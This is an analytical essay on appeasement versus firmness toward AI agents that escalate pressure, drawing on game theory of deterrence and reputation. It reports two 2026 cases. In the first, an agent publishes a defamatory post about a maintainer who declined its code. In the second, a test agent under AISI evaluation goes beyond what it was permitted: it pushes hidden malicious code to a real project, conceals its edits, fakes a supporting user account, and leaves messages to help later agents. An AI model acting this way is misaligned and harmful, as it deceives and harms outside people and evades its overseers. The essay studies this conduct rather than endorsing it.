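# Appeasement and Firmness Toward AI Agents That Escalate Pressure

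## Two cases in which an AI agent pressed a person who had refused it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and accounts, which lets it act over many steps with little supervision. In 2026 a few of these agents pressured people who had refused them something. One published an attack on the character of a volunteer programmer who had declined its code, and another invented a satisfied user to vouch for it. A person under such pressure can appease the agent by making concessions to end the pressure or prevent more. They can also be firm and stick to what they would have decided without the pressure.

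The usual argument against appeasement, drawn from dealings between people and between states, is that giving in teaches the aggressor and anyone watching that pressure works. This depends on the aggressor remembering what happened, others recognising the aggressor next time, and the experience changing what the aggressor does. Blackmailers and governments mostly meet those conditions, but an AI agent may not, and how fully it meets them depends on its design.

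### How an agent is put together

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, a model cannot post a comment or open a web page, and it keeps nothing between conversations. A second program sends the model its instructions and a record of the work so far. The model responds with a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or publish a page. The second program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This loop can run for days without a human reading along.

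The agents in both cases worked on GitHub, a website where programmers keep software projects and discuss changes to them. Anyone with an account can open a "pull request", a proposed change to somebody else's code. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the change into the software or close the request. Much of the world's free software depends on maintainers who do this in their spare time.

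A session is one stretch of work with one running record. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in long tasks the agent periodically stops to summarise what it has done, then continues from the summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls this compaction and describes it as a key part of most long-running uses of models. The agent no longer knows whatever the summary leaves out unless it looks it up again. The summary is lost when the session ends, but the agent can keep a memory file, which is text it saves and reads again at the start of later sessions.

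The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent up and keeps it running. The operator picks the model, writes the first instructions and can switch the agent off. Some operators read everything their agent does, while others check on it once a day or less.

### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. Users download it about 130 million times a month. Like other open-source projects, matplotlib had been getting a surge of poor code written with AI tools, and reviewing it took up the volunteers' time. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the maintainers decided that any new code needs a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change.

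That February, an agent named MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to make part of matplotlib run faster. Shambaugh routinely closed it because he had set the task aside for beginners. He explained in a second post that writing up the task and measuring the gain had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. He had done this to teach somebody, and he thought the effort was wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so the code would have been rejected on its merits as well. But Shambaugh closed the request before that decision, so the agent's main complaint, that he had rejected the author and not the code, was accurate, though incomplete.

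The agent pursued its complaint by going through Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and searching the web for personal information about him. It then published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, accused him of prejudice and presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent made no explicit threat, but Shambaugh read its actions as an attempt to "bully its way into your software" by damaging his name. It is hard to see another purpose for publicly attacking the person who had just refused it and leaving a link where the maintainers would find it.

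Shambaugh later worked out from the agent's public GitHub activity that it had run continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, acting at regular intervals day and night. It published the attack eight hours in and an apology before the run ended, but left the attack online. Shambaugh found no further attacks by the agent, which went on offering code to other projects.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the full discussion. This figure is only his impression and could easily be off, but it suggests that the attack did him real harm. Shambaugh also thought he was unusually well placed to withstand it. He knew at once that he was dealing with software and not an obsessive who might come to his house, and he had hours free that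 day to write a reply. Someone without those advantages might have been more tempted to give in.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published their explanation. The operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents that had come out only weeks before. It had its own accounts and ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's own data. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Scheduled reminders prompted it to check for mentions, find projects, write changes and answer comments. The operator had also told it to blog often, because reading the blog was easier than reading messages from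 the agent.

The operator said they otherwise gave the agent very little guidance, in replies of five to ten words such as "Respond how you want". When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After it passed on the angry reactions to its post about Shambaugh, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional". The operator denied ordering the attack or seeing it before it went up, but did not explain why they let the agent run for six more days.

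That remark about professionalism makes the apology hard to interpret. The agent may have apologised because readers objected, because Shambaugh stood his ground in public, or because its operator had just told it to behave. In a later GitHub comment, the agent wrote that its operator's guidance to work things out with maintainers came only after the incident. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it. Timestamped private messages between the operator and the agent might settle the question, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the public activity.

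The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file that contains an OpenClaw agent's personality and the standing instructions it reads at the start of each session. One passage begins "Don't stand down" and continues "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." An agent with these instructions could easily see the rejection of its code as bullying. Another passage reads "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." The file also described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included a rule against being an asshole, which evidently did not prevent the agent's behavior. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the document was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get a model past its safety training.

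Both the operator and the agent could edit SOUL.md, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added. A person may have written this instruction to be combative, or the agent may have written it for itself, perhaps after spending time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If the agent wrote it, an experience in one session would have changed how it treated people in later ones. The published file doesn't show who wrote the line, because it is a single copy without an edit history.

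Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. For the first possibility, he cited the pace of the work, the style of the posts, and the apology, which would be strange for a troll to write. The posts were full of the habits of AI prose, while the operator's own writing wandered and had spelling mistakes. On the other hand, the operator was anonymous, told a story nobody could check, could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and took six days to speak up. For the last possibility, he noted that nothing like this had happened before, and that researchers at Tsinghua University had estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots.

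The 5% seems fair. The split between the other two is less certain. The best evidence for autonomy is the steady activity around the clock, which shows that software was doing the posting but does much less to rule out that somebody typed one angry instruction to it in the seventh hour. Shambaugh argued that the distinction hardly matters for the harm, and he is probably right. It matters more to somebody deciding whether to give way, because a person who directed the attack would remember that it worked.

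The case ended when Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent's account soon became inactive. He asked GitHub's staff to keep it visible as a record. The matplotlib maintainers never accepted the agent's code.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a maintainer who would not merge, July 2026

In the second case, the operator was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release. In July 2026 it was measuring how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. Each run gave an agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and left it to work alone. Late that month, some of the agents began searching outside the simulation.

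AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took action on the live internet that the test did not allow, and the staff counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in nine of its runs. The totals of 17 and two don't measure how the models compare, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent and, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out, nothing establishes that AISI tested the two models under matching conditions.

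AISI wanted to see the most the models could do, so it had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. The agents had not been told to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. In a number of runs, AISI also used the wrong instructions by mistake, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That probably pushed some agents towards desperate measures, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since AISI saw the same kind of conduct in runs with the right instructions.

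The most serious episode took place between 25 and 28 July. A Mythos 5 agent had failed to solve the challenge by the permitted routes and came to believe, wrongly, that a piece of public software would give it a way into the test network. The software belonged to real developers with no connection to AISI. The agent opened a GitHub account and sent their project a pull request containing a working bug fix and hidden malicious code. The maintainer did not merge it.

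SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange that followed. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas who was not part of the project, read the code and warned the maintainer in the public discussion that it was malicious. The agent denied this and wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It altered the code, rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence, claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to merge. In total, it used three versions of the hidden code, replacing each after somebody caught it.

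The agent then used a second account to fake support for the change. This account posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the change independently and found nothing wrong with it. The first account thanked the second. SecurityBrief UK gives the maintainer's failure to accept the change as the reason for the second account, while SC Media puts more weight on Demir's warning. The agent was facing both by then, and the second account gave the maintainer a reason to accept the change and made Demir look outnumbered.

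The pressure nearly worked on Demir, who did not know that he was arguing with software. He later told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts had made him doubt his own conclusion. After those replies, he ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's model Claude to help him assess it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

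Outside the discussion, the agent emailed the maintainer and another developer, in some cases with harmful downloads, to try to get the access it needed to merge the change itself. When GitHub suspended one of its accounts, it appealed. After Demir's public challenge, it considered starting again under a new identity. According to The Hacker News, the whole attempt to get the code merged lasted 34 hours. The maintainer's refusal ended the pull request, but it was AISI that stopped the agent. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, though it admitted that in several instances only human vigilance had prevented it.

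It is unclear whether the agent took the maintainer for a person. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", and Järviniemi and colleagues found that it had called them simulated on poor grounds. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which plenty of human programmers use. In the institute's later simulated replays, better information did not reliably stop the attack. A maintainer may think he is dealing with a contributor while the agent treats him as part of an exercise. Such an agent may give very little weight to what he thinks of it afterwards.

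AISI also reported that one agent helped later ones, which has no parallel in the matplotlib case. The agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind. Agents in later, separate runs had no memory of its work, but they gained some of it by finding and using the messages.

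### What two refusals can show

Neither Shambaugh nor the maintainer in July gave in, so neither case provides direct evidence about appeasement. Nobody knows whether MJ Rathbun would have moved on quietly if matplotlib had accepted its code, or would have written "Fight back" into its memory file and tried the same thing on the next project. There is little doubt about what giving in would have done in July, since a merge would have given the agent what it needed for its attack.

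The cases show that a refusal can set off escalation in an agent that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody had told to escalate. They are weaker evidence that firmness works. Both decisions held, but the agents stopped for good only when someone who could shut them down did so, in February probably at the target's request. Two cases are also very few, and they may be a skewed sample. Shambaugh's case became public because he refused and then wrote about it, and AISI's because the institute had to review its own records. A maintainer who merges an agent's code to be left alone has no particular reason to tell anyone, and may not know that it was an agent.

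## What counts as pressure, appeasement and firmness

When a maintainer merges an agent's code after an attack, he may have given in, or he may have looked again and found that the code was good. The merge looks the same on GitHub either way. The difference is what he would have decided without the attack.

Appeasement and firmness are both defined by comparing what the target decides under pressure with what the target would have decided without it. The target is the person or group that the agent pressures. A pressure tactic is an act that imposes or threatens harm or a burden in order to change the target's decision. Giving reasons about the merits of the code is not pressure, though repeating one reason in fifty messages does become a burden. Escalation is a move to a more harmful, more burdensome or wider tactic after an earlier attempt has failed. A concession is a change in the target's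 decision, in the direction the agent wants, that the target would not have made without the pressure. Appeasement consists of such concessions.

The economist Thomas Schelling drew a similar contrast for states in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats. If the Americans had left their naval base at Guantanamo when Fidel Castro turned off its water, everyone would have seen it as submission. They could have left without seeming to submit to anyone if a drought had cut off the water and tankers had been too expensive.

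Pressure can also push a decision away from what the person applying it wants. In the 1950s the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, would often say that his country had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, but could not evacuate it under duress. More Chinese pressure only made the Americans more determined to stay. A maintainer who rejects good code because its author attacked him is reacting in a similar way. He may have a sound reason, since a contributor who attacks reviewers is likely to cause trouble later. But he is penalising the attack rather than keeping the decision he would have made without it.

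### What a target can do

"Giving in" to a bully and "standing up" to one each cover several different acts. A target can grant the agent's demand, soften their tone, explain the decision, stay silent, refuse, block the agent's account, or retaliate. Most of these can be combined. For example, a maintainer can refuse a demand, explain why, and block the account.

Whether a response is appeasement or firmness depends on whether the agent gets what it pressed for, whatever the tone. A maintainer who writes three furious paragraphs and then merges the code has appeased the agent. Thanking the agent for its work, apologizing for the delay and closing the request without merging the code is firmness. It is easy to get this backwards because anger looks like strength to bystanders.

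Silence is harder to classify. A person who stops replying after a clear refusal has still refused, but if they haven't decided yet, the request stays open, and an agent with scheduled reminders may ask again the next day.

Concessions can also be made in small steps. Schelling describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. He dips his feet in from the bank, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Similarly, a maintainer might reopen a closed request "just to discuss it", then review half of it, then agree to a trial version. Each step he would not have taken without the pressure is a concession, even if he never merges anything, because the agent has still extracted some of his time.

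### Preventing an attack and stopping one

Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. In his example, a driver who parks across the road can simply wait, leaving the next driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to threaten to ram it, and the threat is weak until he is going too fast to stop. Unlike deterrence, which can wait indefinitely, compellence needs a deadline. It also needs some indication of how much the other side must do and a believable promise that the pressure will end when they comply.

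An agent that attacks after a refusal is trying to compel, and it is badly placed to do so. The maintainer can keep the code unmerged by doing nothing. The agent also has trouble assuring the maintainer that complying will end the harm. In Schelling's ideal case, the harm stops automatically once the victim complies, but a hostile blog post stays up until somebody removes it, and the agent can write another one whatever the maintainer does. Schelling notes that ordinary blackmailers also have trouble giving such assurances. Pfaff (2022) writes in *Coercing Fluently*, a US Army War College study of coercion short of war, that fear of the next demand also gives a weaker party a reason to resist a much stronger one over something trivial.

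If the same threat comes before the decision, it may deter a maintainer from refusing at all, as when an agent is known for attacking people who turn it down. This would be appeasement, but others would see no attack. Schelling observed that giving in to a compellent threat, which demands an action, is easy to see, while someone who holds back because of a deterrent threat, which forbids one, can say he never meant to act. A maintainer who merges a mediocre change out of worry can likewise say that it seemed fine to him.

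Once an attack is under way, the maintainer, too, has a compellence problem. Schelling points out that getting an opponent to stop something he is already doing, such as harassment, is partly compellent because the opponent has to change his behaviour. Firmness by definition includes refusing to merge, which is easy, but it may not help with the harder task of making the agent stop. In both of the 2026 cases, the agents stopped for good only when someone shut them down.

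Strategists also distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which discourages it by threatening a penalty. The seven responses compare as follows.

| Response | Decision on the code | What it does to the agent's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding the substance | Changes | Complies with the agent's demand, so it neither denies nor punishes |
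| Softening the tone | Stays the same | Reassures, without denying or punishing |
| Explaining the decision | Stays the same | Shows what would be acceptable and what would not |
| Staying silent | Stays the same, if there was one | Denies weakly, since the agent may read it as "not yet" |
| Refusing | Stays the same | Denies |
| Blocking | Stays the same | Denies access, and punishes if the account was worth something |
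| Retaliating | Stays the same | Punishes, and is compellent if it continues until the agent stops |

Schelling distinguishes a defence that blocks an attacker from one that tries to discourage him by making him worse off for trying. Denial, such as refusing a merge, blocks at once and works even on an agent that forgets the episode, which is an important advantage with software. To deter as well, the refusal has to lower what the agent, or an observer, expects from the next attempt.

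Punishment works only if the other side dislikes it. The political scientist Robert Jervis warned in *Deterrence and Perception* that one party's punishment may be another's reward, as with Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale rabbit who was happy to land in the brier patch. Similarly, a furious public reply could reward an agent instructed to blog often and look for mentions of itself, because it gives the agent more to write about.

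Threats rarely work without explaining, even though it looks like the weakest item in the table. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe, so Schelling insisted that a threat needs a matching assurance. Pfaff similarly thinks escalation is hard to manage unless the opponent has an "off-ramp", a less damaging alternative to continuing. A maintainer can offer one by saying that a person who understands the change is welcome to submit it. This is a concession if the maintainer invents the exception to calm the agent down, but not if the rule already allowed it.

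### The deterrence model and the spiral model

Refusing an agent's code keeps it out, but how the refusal affects the agent's later conduct is a separate question. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) described two models of how states come to fight, which lead to opposite advice. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to resist, perhaps because it mistook their offers of compromise for weakness. In the spiral model, two states could have settled their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility and relies on threats to protect itself, which confirm the other's fears. Jervis linked the deterrence model to the Second World War and the spiral model to the First, but warned that neither war fits its model closely.

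MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from a course on American foreign policy, describes the mistakes behind each model. A spiral starts when one side punishes the other in the false belief that this will improve its behaviour. In the deterrence model, the appeaser wrongly expects concessions to improve matters, and the other side then wrongly dismisses the appeaser's later warnings as bluff. If this applied to agents, a maintainer who merged one bad change and refused the next could face a worse fight than one who had refused both. The handout also covers cases where rewards and punishments both work, and cases where both fail.

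Jervis thought that people who argue about these models mostly disagree about the adversary's intentions. He advised them to ask what behaviour by the adversary they would count as evidence against their own view (from his 1976 book, quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*).

Escalation alone is poor evidence for either model. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, but Jervis denied that this was a spiral in his sense. Japan wanted to dominate China, the United States would fight to prevent it, and their threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. The same is true of the agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public project in July 2026. It escalated after people resisted, but it had sought access from the start, and a gentler refusal probably would not have stopped it.

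A better test would start many copies of an agent from the same point and vary only the reply. Some would get a courteous refusal, some a harsh refusal with a threat, and some a concession. If the deterrence model is right, the copies that won a concession should press harder the next time they want something, and the ones that received a credible threat should back off. If the spiral model is right, the threatened copies should become more hostile, while a courteous, reassuring refusal should calm the agent even though the decision is the same. If every group escalates about equally often, the reply isn't causing the escalation and neither model is very useful.

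Nobody can run this test on states, and Jervis conceded that questions about what would have prevented the world wars have no conclusive answers. Researchers can, however, rebuild an agent's situation and run it again, as the UK AI Security Institute did after the July incident. But an agent that suspects a test may behave differently, and a maintainer who is being attacked can't rerun the situation.

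Neither model was written for AI agents. Both describe parties with aims and beliefs about each other, and the spiral model usually involves fear as well. There is no good evidence that present agents feel fear, but a spiral may not need it. Language models learn to write from human text, which contains plenty of wounded replies to rejection. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh saying that the agent that attacked him "framed things in the language of oppression". If an agent continues a quarrel the way quarrels usually continue in its training text, a harsh reply could bring a harsher answer even if the agent feels nothing. Reassurance might then work too, by making the exchange resemble a civil disagreement. This is a guess, and the replay test would be a good way to check it.

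The MIT handout describes some states that do not know they are aggressors because they forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it, and it suggests that appeasing them may be safer than threatening them. An AI agent could be in a similar position if it has condensed its record of the work into a summary that leaves out its own attack but keeps the angry response. The handout groups promises of reward and appeasement together as "carrots", but a maintainer can be kind to such an agent without merging its code.

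The spiral model fits poorly when an agent is only pursuing a task. Reassurance would have been irrelevant to the July agent. The deterrence model fits somewhat better, since signs that a maintainer is wavering make another attempt look worthwhile. In this case, it matters more whether the thing demanded adds to the other side's power to take more, which is another of the handout's tests. Accepting the malicious code would have added to that power. When neither kindness nor threats will change the agent's aim, the target has to rely on blocking the attempt.

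A target usually cannot tell which kind of agent he is facing. Jervis advised states in that position to choose policies that would not fail disastrously if they had misjudged the other side, and to combine firmness with reassurance. He admitted that this was difficult and that nobody had fully worked out how to do it. It is easier for a maintainer than for a foreign minister, because a maintainer can refuse without threatening anybody. If he refuses courteously and gives a reason, he concedes nothing to a manipulative agent and leaves a quarrelsome one little to object to. The main risk is that the agent takes politeness as a sign that he might change his mind, so the reply should say plainly that the decision is final.

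### Hard cases

A maintainer may look again at code after an attack, find that it is good and merge it. Calling the merge a concession seems too harsh, although it is one on a strict reading of the definition, since he would never have looked without the attack. An attack can contain information as well as pressure, and the fair comparison removes only the pressure. If he would have merged the code after getting the same arguments in a polite message, the merge is not a concession. If he would have ignored that message, the second look may still be one.

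He may find it hard to answer honestly, because a person under attack has a motive to conclude that the code was fine after all. A colleague who has not seen the attack could review the code instead. Outsiders will still have doubts. After the Cuban missile crisis the United States removed its missiles from Turkey, and Schelling noted a widespread suspicion, which nothing could dispel, that this was part of a bargain. The suspicion later proved correct. An agent that sees an attack followed by a merge has even less evidence, and it could draw the same lesson from an honest change of mind as from a surrender.

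A maintainer who apologises for a curt reply but still rejects the code is firm about the code. If he was curt, he may have owed the apology anyway. Whether an apology is also a concession depends on what the agent is demanding. Schelling noted that coercion sometimes aims only at an acknowledgement of submission. If the agent demands a public statement that the maintainer is prejudiced, and he signs one he doesn't believe just to be left alone, he has conceded, whether or not he accepts the code.

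A maintainer who answers an attack in public, as Shambaugh did, can be firm without retaliating. Correcting false claims is a form of denial because it weakens the attack's effect on readers. Trying to expose the operator or get the account suspended is closer to punishment, though a suspension also cuts off the agent's access. One post can do both, and the maintainer may not be clear about his own motives when he writes it.

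Sometimes the agent's complaint is legitimate. Suppose a maintainer misread the agent's code and rejected it for a fault it doesn't have. Fixing the mistake is not a concession if he would have fixed it for anyone who pointed it out, and refusing because the complaint came with insults would still base the decision on the pressure. The MIT handout suggests that yielding to a legitimate claim is also less dangerous than yielding to an illegitimate one, because it sets a narrower precedent. The maintainer can name the error he is correcting, so that readers have an explanation for the change other than the attack. He can accept the correction and still block the agent's account for its conduct.

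Finally, some agents would escalate whatever the maintainer replied, so his refusal did not cause the escalation. Whether he was firm or conceded still depends on what he would have done without the pressure, not on what the agent would have done after a different reply. If he gives in to an agent that was about to stop anyway, he has still conceded. But when his answer makes no difference to the agent's conduct, conceding won't stop the pressure, and he should judge each reply by what it lets into the project and how much of his time it takes.

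## Why giving in may invite further demands

A maintainer who gives in to one agent may be better off that evening, because the attack might stop and he has lost only a little quality in a file that few people read. The usual objection is that the agent will make further demands, or that others who watched will try the same thing. Economists and political scientists have worked out this argument in detail for shops, governments and kidnappers. It has four premises.

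Giving in can invite further demands only if there are later challengers. A popular software project has plenty of them, and they can be the same agent, other agents, or people who run agents.

A concession to one agent can invite demands from other agents only if they learn how the maintainer treated the first. Anyone can read a discussion on GitHub, but if the maintainer concedes by private email, only the agent that received the email learns of it.

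Observers have to infer something from the concession about the future conduct of the person who made it. They learn nothing new if they already know exactly what he will do, or if they attribute the concession to a bad week.

And they have to press only when they expect to gain. Nobody can encourage or discourage an agent that attacks whatever the odds.

The political scientist Barbara Walter, who applied the argument to separatist movements, lists similar conditions. According to Bormann and Savun's summary in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, the government must face repeated demands, its behaviour must be visible, and challengers must be unsure how determined it is. Walter also requires the cases to resemble each other. For example, a maintainer who gives way over the wording of a help page reveals little about how he would handle a change to the code that checks passwords.

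### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten showed that these premises, though they sound reasonable, do not lead to the conclusion as easily as they seem to. In *The chain store paradox* (1978), he considered a chain that has shops in many towns and faces a possible competitor in each. When a competitor opens, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both of them, or share the market. The same game fits a maintainer who faces a series of agents, where "resisting" means refusing and putting up with the attack. The payoffs below follow the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

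| What happens | Defender gets | Challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger stays away | 2 | 0 |
| The challenger presses and the defender yields | 0 | 0.5 |
| The challenger presses and the defender resists | -1 | -0.5 |

If the challenger and the defender meet only once, the defender yields, because yielding gives it 0 and resisting gives it -1. The challenger can work this out, so it presses. The defender wants the challenger to believe its threat to resist, but once the challenger has pressed, the defender has no reason to carry out the threat.

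Now suppose that he faces twenty challengers in turn, and each sees what happened to those before it. Every challenger presses and the defender yields every time, for a total of 0, even though resisting would lower his payoff by only 1 and each challenger it scared off would add 2. The reason starts with the twentieth challenger. Nobody comes after it, so the defender has no one left to deter and yields. The nineteenth challenger knows that the twentieth will press whatever happens now. Resisting the nineteenth would therefore lower the defender's payoff by 1 without deterring anyone, so he yields again. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth, and so on back to the first.

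Few people would expect a real chain, or a real maintainer, to behave like this. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, the working paper that preceded the article, Selten (1974) called the conflict between plausible behaviour and game theory "disturbing" and suggested that explaining human behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

The backward reasoning works only if everyone knows which encounter is the last, but no maintainer knows which pull request will be his last. Everyone must also know the defender's payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on without end.

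### How a small doubt restores the argument

Kreps and Wilson kept Selten's game, including its known last encounter, but made the challengers uncertain about the defender's type, which only he knows. The challengers think he is most likely the ordinary type, with the payoffs in the table, but that there is a small chance he likes resisting and always does it.

With these payoffs, a challenger stays away if it thinks the chance of resistance is above one half. In the last encounter an ordinary defender yields, so the only resistance comes from the type that always resists. The last challenger therefore stays away if p, the probability that the defender is that type, is above 0.5.

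In the second-to-last encounter, an ordinary defender has some reason to resist, because he might pass for the resisting type. He can't resist every time when p is low, because the last challenger would then learn nothing from his resistance and would press anyway. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its plan, he resists just often enough that a defender who has resisted is equally likely to be either type. The last challenger then expects the same payoff from pressing as from staying away, and stays away half the time. This raises the defender's average payoff by 1, the same amount he lost by resisting.

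So the ordinary type adds as much to the chance of resistance as the resisting type does, making the total 2p. The second-to-last challenger stays away if 2p is above 0.5, which means p is above 0.25. One encounter earlier, the total is 4p and the threshold for p is 0.125. Each additional encounter halves the threshold, so a challenger with n encounters left, including its own, stays away when p is above 0.5 to the power n.

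| Encounters left | Challenger stays away if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | about 0.001 |
| 20 | about 0.000001 |

Suppose p is one in a thousand and there are twenty encounters. The first eleven challengers stay away, and an ordinary defender expects a total of 22, compared with 0 for Selten's defender. If the first challenger presses by mistake, the defender resists. He loses 1 by resisting, but can expect 20 from the other nineteen encounters. Yielding would prove that he is ordinary and leave him with 0 for the whole series.

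Oddly, this early resistance doesn't improve his reputation. Both types would have resisted at that point, so the challengers still put p at one in a thousand. Resisting only preserves their doubt, which a single concession would end for good. Near the end, the doubt is no longer enough to deter the remaining challengers, and they start to risk challenging him.

*Predation and Reputation* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion article in the same issue of the journal, uses models closer to real markets and a whole range of defender types. It also shows that the challengers need not doubt the defender themselves, as long as each is unsure whether the others know that he is ordinary. Kreps and Wilson found that in their game it makes no difference whether there are twenty challengers or one that comes back twenty times.

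The one-in-a-thousand condition is easy to meet, since at least one maintainer in a thousand would plausibly rather abandon a project than merge code from someone who had attacked him. But Kreps and Wilson admitted that they had made reputation unusually fragile, which also makes it unusually valuable. They also suspected that one could get almost any result from such a game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and that game theory doesn't help anyone choose it. Their work shows that the popular argument is coherent, but evidence is needed to determine whether it is true of any particular set of challengers.

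### Where the game fits an AI agent badly

The defender has to care about the future. Kreps and Wilson analyzed the case where he values each encounter less than the one before it. With the payoffs above, an ordinary defender yields at once if the next encounter is worth less than a third as much to him as the present one. A volunteer who plans to leave the project next month may be in that position. Each challenger also has to know how earlier encounters went, so hidden or forgotten histories would change the game.

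The table assumes that yielding is better for the defender than resisting in the encounter itself. Where that isn't true, the defender has reason to resist regardless of reputation. For the maintainer in the July case, merging the malicious code would have been far worse than any amount of badgering, so he should have refused even if he were certain never to hear from an agent again.

The challenger's loss of 0.5 when the defender resists is probably the payoff that fits an agent worst. A competitor that loses a price war has wasted a lot of money, but an agent whose code a maintainer rejects has used only some computing time, which its operator pays for, and the agent may not treat even that as a loss. If a challenger loses only 0.01 when an attempt fails, it stays away only when it thinks the chance of resistance is above 98%. With that loss in Kreps and Wilson's formula, a one-in-a-thousand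 doubt keeps challengers away only when at least about 350 encounters remain, instead of ten. So reputation protects a defender much less against challengers that lose almost nothing by trying.

The agent may be stubborn too. Kreps and Wilson analysed a second game, in which a single challenger repeatedly presses the same defender and might be of a type that gains from pressing even when the defender resists. Both sides now have a reputation to protect, so they play a game of chicken in which each keeps fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give in first. The side more likely to be truly stubborn has the advantage, though the payoffs also matter.

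Suppose the challenger thinks there is a 1% chance that the defender never yields. With the payoffs in the first table, and if the two can press and resist continuously, the contest is evenly balanced under their formula if the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that the challenger never stops. If the defender's estimate is 5%, the challenger gives up immediately half the time. If it is 20%, the defender yields immediately three quarters of the time, unless he is the stubborn type.

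A target who had already read the line "Don't stand down" in MJ Rathbun's instructions would have had some reason to give way early. Still, this kind of standoff requires both sides to have a stake in later rounds. Kreps and Wilson point out that a party who plays only once has little reason to fight for a reputation. A maintainer with years of pull requests ahead of him has more reason to protect his reputation than an agent that will move on to another project tomorrow, if the agent considers its reputation at all.

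### When yielding saves resources for later

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a defender can resist any number of times without it getting harder, but real defenders run out of soldiers, money and patience. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) argues that these limits can make appeasement the better choice, because a defender who fights the first challenger may be too weak to deter the second. Treisman did not assume that concessions would make the aggressor friendlier.

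His model has a central power and two challengers that move one after the other. Each challenger can pay what the power demands or refuse. If it refuses, the power can accept the refusal or fight. A strong power that fights collects the payment and a weak one collects nothing, but both sides lose something in any fight. The challengers don't know whether the power is strong. The new element is that a strong power that has already fought once can collect only part of the payment the second time.

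Suppose a power demands 3 from each of two challengers, fighting costs each side 1, and there is an 80% chance that the power is strong. Suppose also that a first fight halves what the power can collect from a second. A strong power that fights the first challenger gains 3 minus 1, or 2. The second challenger can then pay 3 or fight the weakened power, which would cost it 1.5 plus 1, or 2.5, even if the power is certainly strong. So it fights too, and the power gains another 1.5 minus 1, or 0.5, for a total of 2.5.

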